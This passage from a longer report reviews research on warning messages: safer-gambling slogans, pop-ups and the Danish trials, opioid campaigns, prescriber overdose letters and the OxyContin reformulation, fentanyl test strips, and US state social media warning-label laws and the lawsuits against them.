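In October 2021 most of the British gambling industry switched to the slogan "Take time to think". Newall, Hayes and colleagues tested it in *Evaluation of the “take time to think” safer gambling message*. They had 2,278 online gamblers earn £5 by typing out scrambled letters, then let them keep the money or bet it on roulette. One group saw no slogan, another saw it throughout, and a third group saw it throughout and also had to close a pop-up of it before playing. The slogan had no credible effect on how much people bet, how fast they played, how many spins they made or whether they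 asked to see a website offering help. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three percentage points in the share of the money bet. Also, half of those who gambled made four spins or fewer, so the experiment is weak evidence about people far into a long session.

The same slogan looked better when researchers only asked people what they would do. For *Lower-risk gambling guidelines* (2022), the consultancy BIT showed several campaigns to 2,034 frequent gamblers. More people said they would spend less time gambling after seeing "Take time to think" than after seeing the others, but the campaigns did not differ in how much money people said they would save.

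In 2023 Australia replaced "Gamble responsibly" with seven taglines based on government-commissioned research. Betting companies must use them in advertisements on television, radio, websites and social media. Griffith News' *Will new gamble responsibly taglines impact gambling behaviour* (2023) lists several, including "Chances are you're about to lose" and "What's gambling really costing you?" American and British sports bettors rated the new messages as more helpful than "Gamble responsibly" and "Take time to think", according to Vixio's *'Chances Are You're About To Lose' Called Effective Safer Gambling Message* (2023). These ratings are a reason to prefer the new wording, but they aren't evidence that anyone has bet less because of it.

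### Intentions and stakes in a 2025 trial

A newer British trial measured both people's intentions and their behaviour, although they gambled only with pretend money. *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues, 2025) sent 4,532 gamblers to a mock gambling site in August 2025. One group saw no message, and a second saw an operator's plain description of the available help. A third saw a new message that compared gambling to a rollercoaster and presented safety tools as something for everyone. A fourth saw the rollercoaster message with an added prompt to reflect on their own gambling.

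The researchers asked how likely participants were to take six protective steps, such as setting a spending limit or contacting a helpline. On average, 21.1% of those who had seen no message said they were likely to take a given step, compared with 24.5% of those who had seen either rollercoaster message. The increase came from people whose answers to a standard questionnaire showed no sign of gambling problems. Among those at some risk, the messages made no clear difference, perhaps because about a third already intended to take such steps.

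Participants could also close the site without choosing a game. About 8% of those who saw no message did so, compared with 14% to 17% of those who saw one. Among those who chose a game, people who saw a message staked about as much as people who didn't. The messages may therefore influence whether people start playing more than how much they bet once they start. But the participants had come to take a survey and couldn't win anything, so leaving was unusually easy.

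Many didn't notice the messages. A few minutes later, only 41.5% of those shown the operator's text and 54.5% of those shown the rollercoaster with the prompt correctly remembered seeing a message about safer gambling. The mock site had none of the promotions that distract gamblers on a real one.

### Odds

Slogans contain little that players don't already know, but players might not know the odds. British gambling machines must display their "return to player", the percentage of stakes that they pay back on average. This percentage applies to every bet, and people usually bet their winnings again. At £1 a spin on a machine with a 90% return, a player loses an average of 10p each time, so £20 lasts for about 200 spins, or 20 minutes at one spin every six seconds. A player who sees the 90% figure could easily expect to leave with about £18 instead.

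In online experiments published in 2020, Newall, Walasek and Ludvig found that more gamblers correctly understood the same fact when it was stated as a house edge: "This game keeps 10% of all money bet on average." This wording also made them think they were less likely to win. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* reports that people made better judgments about hypothetical scratch cards when they saw the payback information as a graphic.

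Understanding the odds better doesn't reliably change how people bet. *A Perspective on Age Restrictions and Other Harm Reduction Approaches* cites a study in which warnings gave players the odds to correct false beliefs about winning, but their gambling did not change significantly. A player may expect to lose money and still be willing to pay for the time spent absorbed in the game.

Real players have rarely been shown a clear label, though. In *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels*, Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022) examined how British online operators displayed the odds information that regulators require. Most used a confusing format, small type and obscure help screens. Few customers would have seen the figure while playing, so the failure of these labels is stronger evidence that operators display them badly than that knowing the odds doesn't help.

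### Pop-ups that interrupt play

A pop-up is harder to miss than a label, and it interrupts the absorption that Schüll described. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 papers and found moderate benefits. Pop-ups improved behavior, such as the number of bets or the amount staked, by about 0.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another). The researchers' measures of cognition, which ranged from false beliefs about winning to remembering the message, improved by about 0.4 standard deviations.

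This looks like the best result for any gambling message, but 14 of the 18 studies took place entirely in laboratories, often with students playing for credits. Only two followed people afterwards, for two weeks at most. There were also too few studies of problem gamblers to show whether pop-ups help the people who most need them.

The two studies that used records from a real gambling site show that a "large" effect can still mean a small change in behaviour. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 slot games in a row and asked players whether they wanted to continue. Before the operator introduced it, 5 of 4,220 sessions ended at that point, compared with 45 of 4,205 afterwards. This ninefold increase is one of the largest effects in the meta-analysis, but players still continued in about 99% of sessions.

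#### The text and the pause

A pop-up both stops the game and tells the player something, and either could make her leave. Half of the studies in the meta-analysis compared a pop-up with no interruption, so they can't show which of the two had the effect. *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions*, by Galipeau, Jacques and colleagues, reviews some studies in which a forced pause alone reduced gambling as much as a pause with a message. It also mentions an argument that smoking bans may have been among the more effective protections for gamblers. Many gamblers smoke, and the bans made them leave the machine to do it.

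A later study on the same site gives a rough estimate of how much a message's text adds to the effect of the interruption. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, Auer and Griffiths compared the simple question with a longer message that also appeared after 1,000 games. It told players that few people play that many games, that their chance of winning doesn't grow with time, and that a break often helps. According to Bjørseth and colleagues, 1.4% of sessions ended after the longer message and 0.7% after the simple one. Since both messages interrupted the game, the difference of seven or eight sessions in a thousand plausibly comes from the text. But the operator did not assign players to the messages at random, so other differences between the two periods could have contributed.

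The kind of text probably matters as well. Gaudett, Pellizzari and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 studies in *Evaluating the effectiveness of responsible gambling messages* and concluded that messages asking players to assess their own gambling worked better than messages that gave them information. A question such as "Have you spent more than you can afford?" may help players consider whether the danger applies to them, a step that a general fact about slot machines leaves them to take on their own.

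### Telling players what they have lost

Keeping track of gambling losses is hard. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* describes an experiment in which people read about a gambler who set out with $120, won $60, lost $100 and went home. He had spent $40, but only 64% of participants gave that answer, and a real session might include hundreds of bets. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* reports a comparison of 1,335 Norwegian gamblers' estimates with their actual losses over a month. Those who had lost the most gave the least reliable estimates, so they tend to have the most to learn from a statement of their losses.

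Small laboratory studies have had mixed results on whether telling gamblers how much they have spent or lost helps. In *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure* (McGivern, Hussain and colleagues, 2019), 45 casual gamblers played a rigged roulette game with play money. They bet less after messages about their own spending, but not after generic warnings. In *Information is not enough*, 40 gamblers saw pop-ups showing what percentage of their money they had lost on a virtual slot machine, and their play did not change.

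Account data from a European gambling site were more encouraging. *The use of personalized behavioral feedback for online gamblers* compared 1,015 customers who received feedback on their play with 15,216 matched customers who did not. Those who received feedback spent less time and money gambling, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so these customers may already have been keener to cut down.

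### The Danish trials

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority ran the strongest test of these messages. It persuaded two operators to randomly vary what their customers saw, and analyzed real betting by 11,064 casino players over eight weeks in 2020 and 3,089 sports bettors over about five weeks in 2022.

Some players saw an hourly "reality check" with their time online, total bets and winnings or losses, which they had to dismiss before continuing. Others saw tips, such as not to gamble as a way to make money. On the casino site, a third group got a single warning at login if they already played more than most and their play had recently jumped by 70%. The warning said this might be the start of an unhealthy habit and offered a self-test. On the betting site, a third group got a statement of their wins and losses every two weeks. The table shows how each group's turnover, the total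 amount bet, changed relative to players who saw no message.

| Message | Site | All players | Heaviest-betting quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly reality check | Casino | +4.5% | −9.7% |
| Tips on healthy habits | Casino | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| Warning about high activity | Casino | +8.9% | −3.0% |
| Hourly reality check | Sports betting | +2.1% | −3.9% |
| Tips on healthy habits | Sports betting | +5.5% | +8.3% |
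| Fortnightly statement | Sports betting | +4.6% | −11.4% |

None of the messages reduced betting by a statistically significant amount. The only significant change was the 8.9% rise among casino players assigned to the warning. The warning may not have caused this rise, since most players in that group would not have met the criteria to see it, and turnover did not rise among the heaviest bettors. With six comparisons for all players, one such result could easily be chance.

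The results for heavy bettors are less conclusive than those for all bettors. The fortnightly statement was associated with an 11.4% fall in heavy bettors' turnover, but each group had only about 200 of them, so this could be a real benefit or chance. The trial also could not have detected an effect as small as the one on the slot site, where one long session in a hundred ended early.

The Authority made the messages easy to dismiss and didn't show them during payments, because it wanted to test the effect of the information alone, without the annoyance. It couldn't check whether players read them. So the trials are good evidence against unobtrusive messages of the kind operators already use, but they don't show whether a message that players can't click away would do more. Such a message would work partly by delaying players, which makes it harder to carry on whether or not they learn anything.

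### The dispute over "responsible gambling"

Many researchers object to these messages for reasons beyond their weak effects. "Gamble responsibly" implies that harm comes from irresponsible gamblers, although the operator chose the speed of the game and the music that plays after a loss. Leeds University Business School's *Developing independent gambling harm prevention messages* argues that industry slogans turn attention away from addictive products and stigmatize the people those products harm. An earlier BIT audit, cited by Bokobza and colleagues, likewise found that messages often held players solely responsible and didn't mention the operator's duty of care. People who feel ashamed as a result may be slower to seek help. Messages also give operators a cheap way to appear protective while spending far more on promotion. A report published by the University of Bristol compares the industry's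 advertising budget of over £1.5 billion a year with the £3.3 million spent in 2019 on Bet Regret, a safer-gambling campaign.

Many responsible-gambling programs are based on the Reno Model, which three gambling researchers proposed in 2004. It holds that "the ultimate decision to gamble or not lies with the gambler" and that protections should intrude as little as possible on people who gamble for fun. Operators can point out that most customers do not have a gambling problem, and that messages inform them without taking away their choice. The Danish industry's code of conduct, which goes beyond legal requirements, obliges members to show reality checks and let players decide whether to continue. The industry also agreed to suspend that rule so that the Authority could test it, which it would not have had to do if it cared only about appearances.

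Britain's Gambling Commission counts messages among four preventive measures meant to reduce harm across the whole population, according to Newall, Hayes and colleagues. A message might keep an occasional gambler from developing a problem but do little for someone who already has one and may need a stronger measure, such as self-exclusion. The 2025 trial gives this argument some support, since the messages increased protective intentions only among people without signs of a problem.

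The argument that gamblers make an informed choice is less convincing when operators hide the odds on help screens. But critics have not yet shown that the slogans make people blame gamblers more. In the 2025 trial, 55.5% of participants agreed that people who experience gambling harm are responsible for their situation, and none of the messages changed such views. However, those messages were designed to inform or reduce stigma, and participants saw them only briefly, so the trial can't show how years of "Gamble responsibly" slogans have affected people's views.

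Some British researchers now want messages to name the product as the problem. The Leeds project, which aims to advise the government's review of gambling messages, lists "Gambling products are designed to be addictive" among its best candidates. In one of the project's surveys, about 4,000 British gamblers rated ten messages critical of the industry. People with more serious gambling problems found the messages more relevant to themselves, but were no more likely to say that the messages made them want to gamble less. During the 2026 World Cup, five London boroughs and 25 other local authorities ran a campaign based on one of the project's messages, and by June 25 it had attracted 81,097 clicks. Only the operators' records could show how much the people who clicked went on to bet.

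## Opioids: warning the public, warning prescribers and changing the pill

An adult can buy cigarettes or open a betting account without anyone else's agreement, but can legally get opioid painkillers only by prescription. A warning about opioids can therefore go to the prescriber as well as to the person who takes the pills. It also matters whether that person has taken opioids before and whether they are dependent. Someone who has never taken an opioid has no craving to resist. A patient offered a first prescription after an operation is in pain but not dependent, while someone who is already dependent will feel ill if she stops.

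### Campaigns for the public

The CDC, the main US public health agency, built its Rx Awareness campaign around videos of people recovering from addiction and of families who had lost someone to an overdose. It hoped more people would avoid taking opioids recreationally or choose other treatments for pain. The campaign ran for 14 weeks from September 2017 in parts of four states. In *Assessing the effectiveness of CDC’s Rx Awareness media campaign*, Cordier, Chovnick and colleagues report that self-rated awareness of opioid misuse was higher among people who had seen the campaign than among those who hadn't, and that most people who had seen it intended to ask their doctors about alternatives.

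These results are little help in judging whether anyone took fewer opioids. After the campaign, people rated both what they knew now and what they had known before, which makes it easy to report learning something. When the CDC described its planned pilot survey, it said it wanted to know whether the messages were clear and persuasive, and did not intend the results to measure the campaign's effectiveness.

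Truth Initiative, the organization behind the truth campaign against smoking, ran a similar campaign called The Truth About Opioids in 2019 and 2020. Rath, Perks and colleagues (2021), in *Educating Young Adults about Opioid Misuse*, surveyed adults aged 18 to 34 in six media markets before and after the campaign. Those who had seen a lot of the advertisements had about two and a half times the odds of agreeing that opioid dependence can happen in just five days. Every advertisement contained that sentence, so the result mainly confirms that people remembered it. Viewers who had seen many of them were also more likely to agree that "someone like me" could become dependent, which suggests that some applied the message to themselves. But they were no more likely to think it risky to take prescription opioids once or twice without a doctor's advice.

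Rath and colleagues did not report whether the campaign changed anyone's drug use. About 95% of participants had not misused opioids in the past month, so there was little misuse to reduce. Only 1,434 of the original 4,765 participants answered the second survey.

Comparing people who remember a campaign with people who don't can also mislead. *Stigma and efficacy beliefs regarding opioid use disorder treatment and naloxone* evaluated campaigns that were part of a program to reduce overdose deaths in 67 American communities, and found less stigma among people who recognized the messages. However, people in communities still waiting for the program were not clearly less likely to recognize them, so the campaigns may not have caused the difference in stigma.

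### A billion-dollar campaign about cannabis

The best-designed evaluation of a mass campaign against drugs looked at cannabis, not opioids. The US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004, and Congress required an evaluation. For *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008) interviewed a nationally representative sample of young people in four rounds, with 8,117 in the first and 5,126 in the last. They compared how many advertisements participants recalled in one round with their attitudes and cannabis use in the next, which at least establishes that the exposure came first.

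According to *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009), the campaign reached its audience, with the typical participant recalling two or three antidrug advertisements a week. But cannabis use was the same in 2004 as in 2000, and most analyses found no effect. The effects that did appear were in the wrong direction. Among young people who had not used cannabis, 82.3% of those who saw fewer than four advertisements a month said in the next survey round that they definitely would not use it, compared with 78.4% of those who saw twelve or more. Greater exposure in the third round also predicted starting cannabis use by the fourth, though the confidence interval just reached zero.

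The Government Accountability Office report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* adds that the campaign as a whole had unfavorable effects on starting cannabis use in some subgroups, including girls. It had no effect on quitting among young people who already used cannabis.

Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that the advertisements may have made cannabis use seem more common among teenagers than viewers had assumed. This would differ from reactance, because a teenager could trust the message and still conclude that most of her friends were probably trying the drug. The campaign also added only about a minute a week to what young people already heard from schools and parents.

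The evidence for such a boomerang effect is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence against a substantial benefit. The government did not randomly assign teenagers to see the advertisements, and those already curious about drugs may have paid more attention to them, although the researchers adjusted for many differences between participants. They also ran so many analyses that a few could look unfavorable by chance.

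An opioid campaign could also make misuse look normal. That would give a false impression, because in 2018 about 5.6% of young American adults had misused opioids in the past year. Exaggerating the danger can mislead people too. *Just say know*, a history of British drug education, describes a 1980s heroin campaign that 95% of surveyed young people had heard of. Afterwards, they said they would be less likely to accept heroin from a friend, but more of them also believed that using it inevitably led to death, which anyone who knew someone using heroin could see was false.

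### Patients and their prescribers

Advice for patients can be more specific than a television advertisement. *The Opioid Safety Toolkit* reports a trial in which people taking prescribed opioids for pain were randomly assigned to receive an interactive safety guide or not. Immediately afterwards, 41.4% of those who received it intended to get naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, compared with 15.4% of the others. Guide recipients also knew more about overdoses. But four weeks later, they had not reduced risky behavior, such as raising their dose or combining opioids with other sedating drugs, any more than the comparison group had. The participants already had prescriptions, so the trial doesn't show whether a warning would lead someone to decline a first one.

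Doctors have more say over that first prescription, and false information about addiction had helped persuade them to prescribe more. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) describes how Purdue Pharma marketed OxyContin, a long-acting form of the opioid oxycodone, after introducing it in 1996. Its advertising cited a letter of about 100 words to a medical journal as a study in which only four of 11,882 patients had become addicted. OxyContin sales grew from $45 million in 1996 to $1.5 billion in 2003. In 2007 Purdue paid $600 million in fines and admitted that it had intended to mislead people about the risk of addiction.

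Jason Doctor and his coauthors tested whether accurate and personal information would make clinicians more cautious. Their trial, published in 2018, covered 826 clinicians in San Diego County who had prescribed opioids or certain other controlled drugs to 167 people who later died of an overdose. The county medical examiner sent a randomly chosen group of these clinicians a letter about their patient's death, with advice on safer prescribing. Over the next three months, the total dose of opioids they prescribed fell by 9.7% relative to that of clinicians who received no letter.

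Doctor, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing*, found that the difference was still 7.1% four to twelve months after the letter (confidence interval 0.4% to 13.8%). Clinicians who received the letter also reduced the share of new patients they started on opioids by 2 percentage points more than those who did not. High-dose prescriptions had fallen at first, but the groups no longer differed clearly. The lasting benefit was therefore clearest for patients who had not yet started opioids. Patients on high doses were more likely to be dependent already.

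Most of the decline in prescribing had other causes. In the comparison group, which received no letter, the adjusted average dose per clinician fell from the equivalent of 329 milligrams of morphine a week to 142.

Doctor and colleagues suggest that the letter also did more than inform clinicians, who may have felt watched, responded to the medical examiner's authority, or found the danger easier to bring to mind after a death in their own practice. Doctor told KFF Health News' *Clinicians Who Learn Of A Patient’s Opioid Death Modestly Cut Back* that with general statistics about the crisis, "it always feels like it is happening elsewhere". The trial can't separate these explanations. A useful comparison would be a letter from the same medical examiner that contained only county-wide figures.

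Even clinicians benefited from help in acting on their intentions. *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing* (Doctor, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of the letter among 541 clinicians in Los Angeles County. One was the standard letter, and the other added a plan for clinicians to have the letter's recommendations at hand when their next patient came in with pain. Opioid prescribing fell by 12.85% more among clinicians who received the plan than among those who received the standard letter.

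#### Why a warning works better on a prescriber

Clinicians have present bias too, but their immediate reward for prescribing is much smaller than the user's reward for using. Suppose a tired doctor gains 2 units by writing the usual prescription and avoiding an awkward conversation. If her β is 0.6, like that of the woman with the video app, she will refuse if she expects the later harm to exceed 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3 units. The woman's threshold was 16.7 because the videos gave her 10 units of pleasure. For someone in opioid withdrawal, the immediate relief from another dose is presumably worth far more than 10.

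The doctor's problem is different because the harm happens to someone else. She may never hear that a former patient has died, so her experience makes opioids look safer than they are. The letter corrects that impression, and she can act on it without overcoming a craving. American doctors were slow to give up smoking, but those who received the letter cut their opioid prescribing by a tenth within three months, which is a much easier change to make.

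Neither trial measured what happened to patients. Someone who never starts taking opioids avoids the risk of dependence, but a patient who is already dependent may look for the drug elsewhere if her doctor cuts her dose.

### A pill that was harder to crush

In August 2010 Purdue changed the OxyContin pill, which could affect users even if they did not believe or remember a warning. The original pill contained a large dose of oxycodone that it released over 12 hours. People could crush it into powder and snort or inject the whole dose at once. The new pill turned gummy when crushed, but worked as before for patients who swallowed it. Purdue stopped shipping the old version on August 5 and began shipping the new one four days later, with no public notice.

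The change worked as intended for OxyContin. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, report that misuse fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after little change in the previous decade. Users' accounts suggest that the two trends are connected. In a survey by Cicero and Ellis of 153 people who had used OxyContin, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that group had switched to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether.

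Alpert and colleagues tested whether the new pill had caused the rise in heroin deaths by comparing states. Deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, as expected if the new pill was the cause. This pattern began the year after the change. Before then, heroin deaths had followed nearly identical paths in states with high and low misuse. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise. The researchers estimated that each percentage-point drop in OxyContin misuse caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. In a state of ten million, a drop of a tenth of a point would mean roughly 10,000 fewer people misusing OxyContin and 31 more heroin deaths.

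Extending these results to the whole country, they attributed up to 80% of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill. They found no effect on total overdose deaths, because the changes in heroin and other opioid deaths largely canceled out.

Using monthly data, Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, the month after the switch. They concluded that each opioid death prevented had led to one heroin death. The increase was largest in states where both heroin and oxycodone had been widely available, which suggests that the harm depended on how easily people could find a substitute.

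#### Was OxyContin the main cause?

Some researchers doubt that OxyContin alone mattered so much. Compton and others noted that heroin use had started to rise before 2010, though this doesn't explain why deaths accelerated so sharply that year. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied overdoses in West Virginia, where most prescription opioid pills were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone. The shift to illegal opioids there fitted the peak in shipments of all these pills, in the third quarter of 2011, somewhat better than it fitted the release of the new OxyContin.

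This evidence comes from a single state, and the two events were only a year apart. If Lundstrom and colleagues are right, Purdue's change mattered less than the broader decline in supply. But dependent people would still have turned to heroin when pills became harder to get, and the same could happen when doctors respond to a warning by prescribing less.

Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states through 2017 and found that deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine, and total overdose deaths, rose faster where OxyContin misuse had been more common. Alpert told the American Economic Association that a pill that was harder to misuse might reduce the number of people who started, but Powell and Pacula argue that the influx of new customers had helped illegal drug markets to grow. Other differences between states could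 have mattered more as the years passed, so their conclusion about the long run is less secure than the finding that users initially shifted to heroin.

Making one product less appealing can move dependent users to a more dangerous one. Smokers who switched to "light" cigarettes also found a substitute, but people who switched from pills to heroin got a drug with no reliable dose, from a market that was about to become deadlier. A time limit on one chatbot could send its heaviest users to another with fewer protections. This risk is smaller for people who have not started, since they have no dependence to satisfy. The best time to restrict access to opioids is therefore before a patient becomes dependent, and people who are already dependent need treatment that makes it easier to stop.

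### Knowing about fentanyl

Dealers increasingly mix other drugs with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as potent as heroin. Many people already know this. In CDC's (2025) evaluation of its Stop Overdose campaign, 90% of young adults who had not seen the online advertisements agreed that other drugs might contain fentanyl, as did 85% of those who had. Those who had seen the advertisements were somewhat more likely to carry naloxone (54% versus 47%), but the agency treated this difference as significant only at the 80% confidence level, well below the usual 95%.

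A separate survey covered the same campaign's radio advertisements. The share of listeners who felt confident that they could protect themselves from a fentanyl overdose was 77% before the advertisements aired and 85% while they were running. Greater confidence is good only if the listeners really could protect themselves. It might also lead people to take fewer precautions, as with the naive phone user who saw no need for a blocker.

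More specific knowledge may help. In *Just another thing for me to stress off of*, researchers told people who used opioids that their urine had tested positive for fentanyl. All of them had known that fentanyl was spreading, and some thought exposure was inevitable, but the personal result made them more concerned. Test strips can detect fentanyl before a person takes a drug, but using one requires effort when she may badly want the drug. Most participants in *It's my frenemy*, an interview study at a syringe program in Philadelphia, knew about the strips but didn't use them.

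Vickers-Smith, Gelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Fentanyl Test Strip Use and Overdose Risk Reduction Behaviors*, followed 732 people who used drugs in Kentucky, New York and Ohio for 28 days. Those who had recently used test strips took more precautions, scoring 7.4 on a 15-point scale, compared with 6.5 for the others. They were 10% more likely to have naloxone nearby and 50% more likely to throw away drugs that seemed bad, but less likely to avoid injecting.

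Before adjustment, people who used the strips had twice the risk of a nonfatal overdose. They also used more fentanyl and heroin and injected more often, so they may have tested their drugs because they were in greater danger. After adjustment, the difference was no longer clear (risk ratio 1.20, confidence interval 0.70 to 2.06). The strips may still have helped, because the study adjusted for the precautions people took, which could have hidden any benefit from being more careful. The study also didn't randomly assign people to use strips or examine what they did after a positive result.

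Precautions are probably a more realistic goal than abstinence for someone who is dependent. Without giving up the drug, she can pick up naloxone before a craving starts and ask a friend to stay with her while she uses. Staff at the syringe programs interviewed for *Responding to a surge in overdose deaths* disagreed about how much fentanyl test strips help. One estimated that 90% of people did something differently after a positive result, such as using less or injecting more slowly. Another thought the strips were losing their value for people who already had a tolerance for fentanyl. This staff member also said that people with no tolerance, who were in the most danger from fentanyl, usually didn't test.

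## Warnings and usage reminders on social media

In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, called for warning labels on social media like those on cigarettes. He wrote in the *New York Times* that tobacco studies show labels can raise awareness and change behavior. *State Mandated Social Media Warning Labels Open New Front* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that he also cited a survey in which 76% of respondents said a Surgeon General's warning would lead them to limit or monitor their children's social media use. By the end of 2025, Colorado, Minnesota, California and New York had passed laws requiring warnings.

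The tobacco evidence only partly supports Murthy. In the most encouraging trial, pictures on cigarette packs helped slightly more smokers quit for a week than text did, but the messages that California and Minnesota have written are text. The survey measured only what people said they would do. Rachel Rodgers, a psychologist at Northeastern University, told Ratnam that other restrictions, such as bans on smoking in public places, probably make cigarette labels more effective. She also thinks most teenagers have already heard that heavy social media use could harm them. As an example of a failed label, she cited the one France has required since 2017 on advertisements with digitally slimmed models, which has not stopped people from comparing themselves with the models.

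### When the message appears

A message on a phone, unlike a warning printed on a cigarette pack, has to appear at a particular moment, and the states have chosen different moments.

Minnesota's law requires a warning each time someone of any age opens a social media platform. The warning stays on the screen until the user leaves or acknowledges the potential for harm and chooses to continue. Someone who opens these apps 20 times a day would see it about 600 times a month, as often as a pack-a-day smoker sees the pack. The woman with the video app would have seen it when she opened the app to answer a message, which was a good reason to open it. She would not have seen it again if she then kept scrolling until midnight.

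California's law covers only minors but requires more warnings the longer they use an app. When they first log in each day, a warning must fill at least a quarter of the screen for ten seconds, unless they dismiss it. After three hours on the app, a warning that can't be dismissed must cover three quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, and it returns every hour after that. A teenager who splits five hours of social media a day among three apps might never see the larger warning.

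Colorado lets companies design their own message for minors or use a standard one. The standard message appears after an hour of use in a day, or during any use between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeats at least every 30 minutes. Of these three designs, it would be the most likely to reach a teenager who is still online after planning to be asleep by 11 p.m.

### Can a state make a company warn its users?

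NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok, has sued over all four laws. A federal judge blocked Colorado's in November 2025, before it took effect. The state appealed, and 43 states and the District of Columbia asked the appeals court to restore the law (Curley, 2026, *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*). It was still blocked in November 2026, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

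Minnesota's law took effect on July 1, 2026, and no judge had blocked it. But the attorney general agreed not to enforce it immediately, so the court had time to consider NetChoice's challenge (MPR News, 2026). In August the state was still asking the judge to dismiss the case (MediaPost, 2026, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*). California's law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) covered the suit against it in October, and NetChoice announced its New York suit on November 13 (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). With one law blocked, one unenforced when it began and two yet to start, researchers have had little chance to study how mandatory labels affect people's use.

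The lawsuits depend on the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. NetChoice argues in its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Minnesota is forcing companies to deliver the government's opinion on a disputed question. It says the state has plenty of other ways to reach people, such as public campaigns and school lessons.

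Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado accepted a similar argument in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. He agreed that Colorado had a compelling interest in telling young people about the risks of social media, but he thought the state could inform them itself or encourage companies to do so.

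Colorado had argued that government messages and school classes could not replace a warning at the point of use. This is plausible, since having a danger in mind at the moment of use seems to matter more than having heard of it. But Martínez noted that the state had offered no evidence for the claim. Even if it were true, he wrote, quoting the Supreme Court, a state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced". Any warning label would struggle to meet that standard. The cigarette pictures that Brewer and colleagues tested helped about two more smokers in a hundred to stop for a week, and an equally effective social media label might still fail in court.

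The states want judges to apply an easier test. Under it, governments may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech, such as calorie counts on menus, if the requirement is reasonably related to a public interest and not too burdensome. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) that signing in to a platform is a commercial transaction, because users let the company show them advertisements in exchange for the service. The office concedes that studies have not definitively proved that social media causes poor mental health, but it says that nobody seriously disputes the correlation and that the state claims nothing more in its label.

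The first version of the label was less cautious. In February 2026 Minnesota's health department published four pages of warnings, including some on platform algorithms, frequent notifications and infinite scrolling. After NetChoice sued, the department replaced them with a single message that cites studies linking "too much social media use" to anxiety, depression and other problems, and gives a crisis line number.

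So users now read about a general harm on a label that might have explained how the apps hold their attention. Legal pressure probably pushes states toward such warnings, since the statements that companies find hardest to dispute tend to be ones users have already heard. NetChoice also complains that the new message doesn't define "too much". The criticism is fair on psychological grounds too, because a heavy user can easily decide that the phrase applies to somebody else.

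### Fifteen messages, rated

Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use* describes a study, published in September 2026, in which Anna Grummon, Thomas Robinson and their colleagues tested possible labels. They showed 15 messages, laid out as if on an Instagram page, to 1,012 people aged 13 to 29. Thirteen were health warnings, including California's. One suggested taking a break from the screen, much as TikTok already does, and one was a control message about seatbelts. Participants rated how much each message discouraged them from wanting to use social media and how much it raised their awareness of the harms.

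Participants rated every health warning as more discouraging than the control. The control was a weak comparison, since it was a message about seatbelts and gave no reason to close Instagram. The break suggestion is a better comparison because it asks people to stop without mentioning harm. HealthDay (2026) reports that the other health warnings scored an average of 0.16 to 0.30 higher than the break suggestion, while the addiction warning scored only 0.07 higher, which was not a clear difference.

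Participants thought the addiction warning made them more aware of the harms than the break suggestion did, but they apparently took it as information and didn't feel much more discouraged from using social media. Warnings about depression, anxiety and mental health in general got the highest ratings. Grummon suggests this may be because people can picture these things happening to themselves or their friends. California's long, legally cautious message did about as well as the other health warnings, so careful wording may not make a warning much less effective.

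The study did not measure social media use. Robinson said participants felt the messages would reduce it, but British gamblers also expected "Take time to think" to help them, and it had no credible effect on their betting. Participants also compared 15 messages in one sitting, whereas a Minnesotan would see the same message day after day. The ratings are useful for choosing between drafts, but it is still unknown whether any of the drafts works. Grummon says researchers need to find out how pop-up warnings change behavior.

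### When a reminder makes the app look trustworthy

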